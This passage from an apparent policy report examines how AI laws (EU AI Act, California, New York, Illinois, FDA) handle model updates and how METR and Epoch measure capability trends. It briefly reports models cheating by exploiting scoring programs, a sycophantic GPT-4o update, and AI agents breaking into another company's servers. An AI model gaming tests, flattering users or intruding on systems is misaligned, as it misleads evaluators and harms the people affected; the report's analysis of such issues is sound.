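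Developers have to update the report when they have reason to think that this justification no longer holds. The reason could be further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident, or evidence that the original tests were less valid than they seemed. Several of these can happen without any change to the weights. If a developer makes a deliberate change that requires an update, it has to finish the new risk assessment before the change reaches the market. For its most capable models, it also has to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed. The Code therefore relies less on version names than on developers noticing and admitting that the risk has changed.

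Under the guidelines, another company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 2 × 10²⁵, which is itself above the systemic-risk threshold. If the original model has systemic risk, the new provider also has to notify the Commission and meet the duties for such models, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

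Very few modifications come near the one-third threshold. Orrick, a law firm, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure that smaller modifications comply. Smaller modifications can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. Jack Morris used a minute fraction of the original computing power to make gpt-oss-20b behave like a base model again. The one-third rule measures the computing power used for the modification, which is easier to establish than how much the model's behaviour changed. An authority could measure the change in behaviour more directly by giving both versions the same prompts and comparing the answers, but it would then have to decide how much difference makes a new model.

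### Three American states

California was the first state to pass a law of this kind, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The text, reproduced in the AGORA database's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes operations used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company can't stay below the threshold by counting each version's extra training separately.

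A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A system card containing this information meets the requirement, and no official has to approve the model.

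SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". A large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report. It may choose a lenient standard, such as a large jump on its own tests of dangerous abilities. An update like the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 might not meet that standard, because it changed the model's manner more than its ability to cause a catastrophe. However, the developer must follow its own framework and may not mislead the public about doing so. Journalists and competitors can also read the framework and check whether a release should have had a report.

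This definition is weaker than Article 3(23), but it may suit models better for now. European regulators can check whether a change goes beyond a stated purpose and an earlier assessment. A frontier model can be used for almost anything, so legislators would have struggled to write a general test for how much change is too much, whereas the developer at least knows what it has changed.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and the same phrase. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act's text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew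 it every two years, or sooner if their details change. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not its models. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois added an independent audit requirement when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first state to require such an audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and an audit start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The firm thinks the three similar state laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because the large developers operate everywhere.

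Under Illinois SB 315, the auditor examines the company. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the auditor's tasks as judging whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assessing its internal controls, identifying material deviations and recommending improvements. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gave the auditor access to unredacted safety documents and barred financial ties between the auditor and the developer, but didn't require the auditor to test a model. An auditor could therefore confirm in March that a company follows its procedures, and the company could release two new versions before the next audit. Whether the public learns anything reliable about those versions depends on whether the procedures are good.

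Congress may change this. As of late November 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed on 19 November to let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her proposal would still use the number of training operations to decide which developers the bill covers.

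### What medical devices have already taught regulators

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished between locked and adaptive algorithms in medical software. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same X-ray might get a different result next year. The AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2019 were typically locked. The FDA's term is narrower than "frozen" as used for language models, because a chatbot that draws its words at random isn't locked even if its weights are frozen.

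A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. Manufacturers of software that improves with more data therefore had to get a review for each improvement or leave the software unchanged. The FDA addressed this with the predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with the device. The FDA reviews both, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024.

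According to the guidance, a plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update, including the results the new version must achieve. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The manufacturer must also state whether updates will be automatic, and whether all devices will receive the same one or some will adapt to local conditions. If an update fails its test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

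Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, is an early example. The software guides people without specialist training in taking ultrasound pictures of the heart. Its maker, Caption Health, included a change control plan so that it could retrain the algorithms and release better versions after they passed agreed tests. The FDA also created a new class for this type of device. Makers in this class must state in advance how large a change would have to be to affect safety, and which measures and pass marks they will use to test smaller changes.

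The FDA said in January 2025 that it had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Most have no such plan, so their makers still need to ask the FDA before making a significant change. The plans may also suit medical devices better than general-purpose models. Caption Guidance is used for one task, and specialists can judge whether a picture is good enough. The developer of a chatbot would have to list future changes to it and set pass marks for millions of uses.

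Even when a plan allows a device to change, the FDA keeps one fixed version as a point of comparison. Manufacturers often get a new device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under its plan, the law requires a comparison with the version the FDA originally reviewed. Otherwise, each device could be slightly worse than the updated form of the one before it, and the standard would fall over several rounds without anyone deciding to lower it.

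### Laws built for models that stand still

State and European lawmakers use computing power as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and so knows early whether the law will apply. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend better definitions every year, considering whether developers can apply them early, whether they are simple, and whether outsiders can verify them. Training compute meets the first two criteria fairly well, but outsiders can usually only estimate it.

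The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's rules for systemic risk but outside California's law, though its abilities are the same in both places. Better training methods let a company build an equally capable model with less computing power each year, and a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for this.

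Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that continual learning would make these problems much worse. If models can gain abilities while people use them, a number calculated before release becomes a less reliable guide to which models deserve regulation. If each user's copy learns separately, there will be at least as many models as users, which he thinks could end model-based regulation altogether.

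The total in the American laws includes modifications that "the developer applies" to a model. This clearly covers a developer retraining a model overnight on its users' conversations. It is much less clear whether it covers a copy on a company's own servers that learns from that company's staff. Each copy might also need very little computing power to learn something dangerous. A technology lawyer writing in Mint cites an MIT experiment in which a model with one billion weights trained itself on notes it had written, and went from solving none of the puzzles in a test set to solving over 70%. The test set was small and simplified, but the model was far below any legal threshold both before and after the training.

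Audits would also go out of date quickly. Wilf-Townsend asks what happens if an auditor finds that a model gives little help with biological weapons, and a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory then uses it in a way that gradually adds to its abilities, perhaps without intending to. Users might also accidentally weaken a safeguard. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois would be less affected because it examines the company's procedures, but the auditor would need to check that those procedures cover what happens after release.

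Liability can also be difficult to assign when a model changes after its release. Wilf-Townsend describes a developer that successfully trains its model not to discriminate by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers. Over time, an insurance agent's use unintentionally teaches the model to discriminate against clients. The agent's use caused the harm, but the agent didn't intend it and probably couldn't have detected it. The developer understands models best, but it took sensible precautions and no longer controls this copy. The software company knew the risks of the insurance business and may have been able to add safeguards.

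Today, the companies that know most about models also control them, so they are a natural target for regulation. Continual learning could shift some of that control to people who can't run tests. If a model that kept learning began discriminating against some insurance applicants, investigators would have to give the same applications to saved copies from different dates to find out when it started. A law could require companies to keep such copies, but storing them would be expensive if every customer had a different model.

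Mint proposes a simpler rule. Electricity companies are responsible for the supply up to the meter, and households for the wiring and appliances behind it. Similarly, a developer would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning, and its liability would then end. Whoever deploys the learning model would pay for any harm it causes, however careful they were. This would give businesses a strong reason to check what their models learn, and victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

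But the comparison with electricity fits badly, because a power company doesn't control what a toaster does, whereas the developer designs the method by which the model learns and may keep running the model on its own servers. A small insurance office also can't test whether its copy has started to discriminate, and if a large claim bankrupts it, strict liability won't compensate anyone. It seems more sensible to share liability, with deployers answering for how they train their copies and developers for harms that their learning method makes likely and that deployers can't see. Courts would still have trouble deciding which kind of harm they were dealing with, especially if nobody had kept the old weights.

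Wilf-Townsend says that all of this is speculative. Continual learning may be little more than better memory. If it does change what models can do, he expects pressure for continuous monitoring, for inspections of individual copies, or for rules about how developers allow models to change. Monitoring every user's copy would raise serious privacy problems. Rules for the learning method look more practical, and the FDA already takes a similar approach with its change control plans, in which regulators approve a procedure and its limits before the software changes.

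### Regulating companies instead of models

Some researchers think the model is the wrong thing to regulate, even while its weights are frozen. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose applying the rules to companies above a certain size, measured for example by their spending on AI research. They argue that much of the danger comes from company practices that continue from one version to the next, such as how a company protects its weights, uses unreleased models internally and responds to warnings. Under their approach, a university that trained one large model wouldn't face the same burden as a company that trains them constantly, and a rich company couldn't escape the rules by keeping each model just under a threshold.

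Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, reach a more moderate conclusion in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They think that testing each model before release will become less informative as systems improve without changes to the model, so they also want rules for companies, systems, agents and cloud providers. But they expect model tests to remain important and want to add to them, not replace them. Most of them work for a company that such rules would cover, yet they ask for more kinds of oversight.

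The American state laws already combine the two approaches. The revenue test, the safety framework, the whistleblower protections and the Illinois audit all concern the company. All three states also require the company to send officials regular summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from using frontier models internally. This matters for the many checkpoints that never become public versions, because a rule that applied only at release would miss an unreleased model that did harm inside the company or escaped from a test there.

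Rules for companies also work better with frequent updates. If a developer released a new version every week, 52 transparency reports a year would soon become a formality, while a yearly audit could still check whether the company tested each version properly. The disadvantage is that an auditor may approve procedures that still let a bad model through, as OpenAI's procedures did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

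According to Wilf-Townsend, continual learning would also cause problems for company rules, because they mostly govern what a company does while it develops a model. If a model changes in important ways after release, while people are using it, good conduct during development offers less protection. He sees other reasons to favour company rules, but he doesn't think such rules avoid this problem.

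How serious this is depends largely on who runs the learning copies, which he leaves open. If the developer hosts them all, a rule for companies could require it to test samples, limit how far the copies may change and reset those that go wrong. The developer would be responsible for the learning much as it is for training. If the weights are on users' computers, the developer may not know that a copy has changed. A rule for companies would then fail for the same reason as a rule for models, and regulators would have to deal with the users directly.

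### One update under three sets of rules

Suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays and flags the urgent ones for a doctor. The software uses a fixed snapshot of a frontier developer's general-purpose model through an API. The developer then trains the model further with reinforcement learning, releases a new version, and announces that it will shut down the old snapshot in six months. The X-ray company has to decide whether it can switch to the new version.

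California's SB 53 requires the developer to publish a transparency report if the release counts as a new frontier model or if the modification is substantial by the developer's own published criteria. The report covers catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons and serious cyberattacks, and doesn't address X-rays. The X-ray company has no duties under the law because it hasn't trained a frontier model.

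In the EU, the new version counts as the same model because it comes from the same pretraining run, so the developer has to keep that model's documentation up to date. If the developer signed the Code of Practice and the extra training materially changed the risks, it must also update its Model Report before the release. For the X-ray software, assuming that the high-risk rules have come into force and apply to it, the company has to check whether its own conformity assessment allowed for a change of model.

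Suppose it did, on condition that the software flags at least 90% of urgent X-rays in every age group. The company gives the same X-rays to both versions. The new one flags 95% of urgent cases overall, up from 93%, but only 86 out of 100 among patients over 80. With 100 cases, the true rate for that group could plausibly be from about 78% to 91%, so the shortfall might be due to chance. A well-written assessment would say how many cases to test and whether the measured rate itself has to reach 90%. If it does, the new version is outside the limits, and the change is a substantial modification that needs a new conformity assessment.

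In the United States, the FDA would ask whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Replacing the model that reads the X-rays clearly could, so without a change control plan the company needs a new submission. If it has a plan with the same 90% condition, it can't use the plan for this update because the new model failed that condition among older patients. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept a plan for replacing another company's entire model, since in its guidance it asks for specific changes that the manufacturer can verify.

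| What the X-ray company finds or does | California | EU AI Act, for the X-ray software | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new version stays within limits fixed in advance | Report from the model's developer, if the criteria apply | No new assessment | No new submission, if an authorised plan covers the change |
| It flags too few urgent cases among older patients | Same as above | New conformity assessment | New submission |
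| The company also uses it to recommend treatment | Same as above | New conformity assessment, because the purpose has changed | New submission, because the intended use has changed |

The X-ray company has six months to fix the problem with older patients, find another model or complete the new assessments before the developer withdraws the version it originally tested. If the company had requested the model by a moving alias, the new version would have started reading patients' X-rays on the day the developer switched the alias, before anyone at the company had tested it.

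## What do scores for successive versions tell forecasters?

A test report describes one version at one time. Forecasters plot the scores of many versions against their release dates and extend the line to estimate what models will be able to do next year. A government that wants defences in place before models can carry out week-long cyberattacks needs such an estimate. The estimate depends on accurate scores, which require each model to stay the same while people test it.

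### From versions to a trend line

The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI agents complete long tasks. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues there, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and averages their successful times. The model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

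*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human time *t*, and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the value of *t* at which the chance is one half.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

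The other widely used series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table shows four versions that appear in both series. The horizons come from the January update by METR (2026), and the index scores and release dates come from Epoch AI. Ranges in brackets show uncertainty.

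| Version | Release date | 50% time horizon, minutes | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 (32 to 106) | 141.8 (139.3 to 147.1) |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 (74 to 201) | 147.1 (144.4 to 153.0) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 (117 to 480) | 150.0 (147.3 to 156.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 (170 to 729) | 149.6 (146.6 to 155.9) |

The two series rank the last two versions differently. Opus 4.5's horizon is 50% longer than GPT-5's, but GPT-5 scores slightly higher on the index. The ranges overlap so much in both series that neither ranking is certain.

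Even a version's date can be ambiguous. Epoch AI lists o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and a release date in April 2025. Since the released o3 differed from the December preview, its score belongs at the April date.

To get a doubling time from two points, a forecaster divides the days between them by the number of doublings. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of 5.3 in 273 days. That is 2.4 doublings, or about 113 days per doubling. Starting from the first GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, gives about 150 days. METR fits a line through all the leading models so that one odd result matters less.

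### How the window changes the forecast

The fitted doubling time still depends heavily on the trend line's start date. The January update gives three values, and the last column below uses each to project from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to early September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
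| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times | 14 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 24 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 49 hours |

METR published a new update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (110 days). If a working week is 40 hours, the result lies between the forecasts from the two shorter windows, and the forecast from the window starting in 2019 was far too low. The comparison is rough because METR had added much longer tasks in the meantime.

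A trend fitted to a short recent period picks up a change of pace, but it rests on few models, and the time-horizon scale may distort it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time a human needs. He found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour early in 2025. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 may come from models crossing the range where difficulty hardly changes.

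Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the trend less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for times based on very few people. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It would not change the doubling time, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. But it would move the forecast date for reaching a given task length by 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the horizon doubles every four. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's harder tasks had attracted stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

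### Measuring an old version again

METR could publish the January figures because it could still run older models. It had enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, adding 73 tasks and removing 15 that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. Scores on the two sets were not directly comparable, so METR retested 14 models. Opus 4.5's score rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the upper end of its range fell from about 21 hours to 12 because the new set had more than twice as many tasks that take a human eight hours or longer. GPT-5's score rose by 55%, and that of a GPT-4 snapshot from November 2023 fell by 57%. Because older models scored lower and newer ones higher, the doubling time of scores since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

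The weights of Opus 4.5 were the same in both tests, so METR could look for the cause of the change in its own methods. It had changed both the tasks and the testing software. When it ran the old tasks in the new software, Opus 4.5 scored 270 minutes, so the rise to 320 came from the new tasks and some random variation between runs, not from the software.

Suppose Opus 4.5 had kept learning from its users after its release. METR could not have told whether the extra 31 minutes in the January test came from the tasks or from what the system had learned. The score would also have had no clear place on the chart, because the system tested in January would have differed from the one released in November. METR could have avoided both problems by saving a fixed snapshot in November and testing that.

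Withdrawn snapshots cause a milder version of this problem. Only 14 of the 33 models in the old series have new scores, partly because some were no longer available. The 14 include a GPT-4 snapshot and o1-preview, which METR ran on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the models. The January trend reuses the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the 197-day figure combines results from two sets of tasks.

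In March 2026 METR corrected past values without rerunning any model. Its calculation had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The best models complete most of the tasks, so the point where their chance of success drops to one half lies near the edge of the data, and a shallower curve reaches it later. The correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). It needed only the stored passes and fails, so it would have worked for a learning system too, but nobody could have rerun that system in its earlier state to check the new figure. The correction hardly affected the trend. Dror Poleg, whose chart uses METR's results file with models up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

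### Joining many tests into one index

Epoch AI says that models usually score close to full marks on a benchmark within one to three years, so a single benchmark can't support a long trend. Epoch therefore calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from many benchmarks, estimating the difficulty of each one and finding the ability score that best explains all of a model's results. If model A took only an old test, model C took only a new one and model B took both, B's results show how much harder the new test is, so Epoch can compare A with C.

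This works only if B was the same model both times. If B had learned a lot between the tests, the new test would look easier than it is, and C's score would come out too low. Epoch's table lists exact names, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, so that readers can match later results to the same snapshot.

The index lets outsiders estimate how far downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four months, or 8 points, since January 2026, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A government that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model could use this lag to guess how soon people could download a model with the same ability. The guess would be rough, because a model can match another on the index and still be weaker at biology or hacking.

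Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no good scale of AI ability exists. One degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, but nobody knows whether a one-point gain on an AI measure always means the same improvement. He therefore thinks that claims about exponential progress, or about a release being a big leap, have a weak basis. This objection applies strongly to statements such as "progress has doubled". It applies less to the four-month lag, which requires only that a higher score means a better model and that the release dates are right.

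### Where the measurements stop working

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks long enough for it to fail. METR's January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on five of them. None was longer than 30 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

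Near this limit, small choices have large effects on the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction. When a METR researcher changed the model's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve was steeper and fell to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are publicly available cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

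One of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) in January that many people overstate the precision of the horizons. Testers have responded by writing longer tasks. Epoch and METR built MirrorCode, in which a model rebuilds existing programs from scratch over days or weeks. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported in July that the best model scored 56%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), still warns in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

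Cheating also affects the result. A model sometimes passes a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and METR's reviewers look for such runs and change their scores. In June 2026, METR got three very different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and it did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds honestly in 40% of runs on 16-hour tasks, cheats in 30% and fails in 30%. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR drops those runs, and 70% if they count as passes. With a slope (β) of about 0.6, which METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply, curves through these three rates give horizons of about 8, 26 and 66 hours. Anyone who compares two versions has to check that METR treated cheating the same way for both.

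The tasks also have answers that a program can check, unlike much real work. For the November update, METR added tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, says that models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

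Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts badly mislead readers about what models can do at work. Data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support him on task length. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their horizon on this work was no more than about three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. But the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had been 23% in March, so it doubled in seven months. Forecasters can't use METR's chart to find how long a real job models can complete, but the task lengths on the chart and at work may still grow together.

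Public series of scores leave out unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. METR doesn't measure every public version either. In May, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon estimate, so the highest point on its chart may not be the best model available.

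### How long a result stays current

METR typically needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, because it has to choose suitable software for the model, run about a thousand attempts and check them for cheating. According to METR's log of updates and Epoch's release dates, METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart 15 days after release, GPT-5.4 after 36 days and Gemini 3 Pro after 77 days.

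If the horizon doubles every *D* days, the frontier horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/*D*) during a delay of *d* days. With a doubling time of four months (122 days) and a report published six weeks after testing, the frontier horizon grows about 27% by publication (2^(42/122) ≈ 1.27). If the best model in the report has a 10-hour horizon, a forecaster should expect the best model on the day of publication to have a horizon of nearly 13 hours. With a 77-day delay, like the one for Gemini 3 Pro, the growth is about 55%. These figures also depend on the window used to estimate the doubling time. Over six weeks, the horizon grows 16% at the 197-day doubling time and 39% at the 89-day one.

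These percentages are averages. Released versions improve in jumps, so on any given day the best public model is either the one the testers evaluated or a newer version. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that by June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. If a report on the leading model appears six weeks after the model's release, another model will therefore typically take the lead about a week later.

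Some of the 17 changes may be too small to be meaningful. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Another edition of the table from Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3 and Fable 5 161.0, with ranges that overlap almost completely. Getting the order of two such versions wrong has little effect on a forecast, because their scores add nearly the same point to the trend line. A safety institute with time to test only one of them would do better to consider what each model can be used for and how many people will use it than which one is in first place that week.

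## Does capability grow only when a new version is released?

Forecasters plot one score for each release, and safety testers write one report for each release. Both treat the release as the moment when capability changes. That is a good approximation only if four assumptions are roughly true:

1. New capability enters a model through training, so a released version can do no more in December than it could in June.
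2. Each version is a small enough step from the last that old tests help testers decide what to look for in the new one.
3. The versions on sale are about as capable as the best models that exist.
4. Models do no serious harm before their release.

None of these assumptions holds completely. The one about harm failed publicly in July 2026, when AI agents running mainly on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's servers.

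### Getting more from the same weights

Goemans and colleagues use the term non-model gains for improvements that don't come from a better base model. The simplest is inference gain, which comes from using more computing power on each answer. A model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and submit the best one. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

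Systems gain comes from the scaffold. Google's Big Sleep connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. Most products built on a model add no dangerous ability, but in autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for a hacking campaign.

Asset gain requires resources that the developer and testers don't have, such as classified data or a government's knowledge of undisclosed security flaws. A government laboratory might find a model far more useful for weapons work than the developer found in testing, and outsiders could hardly estimate by how much.

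Scaffolds are probably the hardest of these for testers to deal with. Few people can afford huge amounts of computing power, and few governments hold the relevant secrets, but a good scaffold costs little to design compared with training a model, and anyone can copy it once someone publishes it.

Researchers tried to measure such gains before they had this name. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with computing power *C* and note its score on a test. They add the improvement and note the new score. Then they estimate *C*′, the computing power needed to train a model that reaches the new score without the improvement:

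compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates, although training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1% of the computing power of the original training. Most of the improvements in the survey had a gain above 5.

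Toolformer's fine-tuning changed the weights slightly, so it technically produced a new snapshot. Other improvements leave the weights unchanged. Asking a model to think step by step, for example, needs no training but makes each answer about ten times as expensive. Davidson and colleagues first put its gain above 9 on many tests, but got much lower figures with data on other models.

The unit breaks down when extra training hardly raises a score, because *C*′ then becomes absurdly large. One estimate for a maths benchmark was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues called some of these figures implausible. The unit also has no meaning for an agent that browses the web, because no amount of training lets a model without a browser do the same task. Goemans and colleagues cite the 2023 survey for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute, but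 Davidson and colleagues trust figures of that size least.

These gains also complicate proposals to limit what AI systems can do. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report citing TechCrunch, OpenAI wants companies to agree on capability limits and to measure them partly by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing evenly among eight tokens.

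A better scaffold doesn't change a model's perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity doesn't measure improvements from step-by-step reasoning, which is why OpenAI would combine it with other tests. A company that relied on perplexity alone could stay within the limit and still sell a much more capable product.

### Two scores for one model on the same day

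The clearest recent example of a scaffold's effect is GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI began to release it in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two sets of scores on the same day. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with human players. All the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* come from the same model playing the same games.

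| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses, or scaffolds, differ in what the model can remember. Under the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between moves, and compresses the history when the conversation grows too long. The best score under the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 under the Standard harness.

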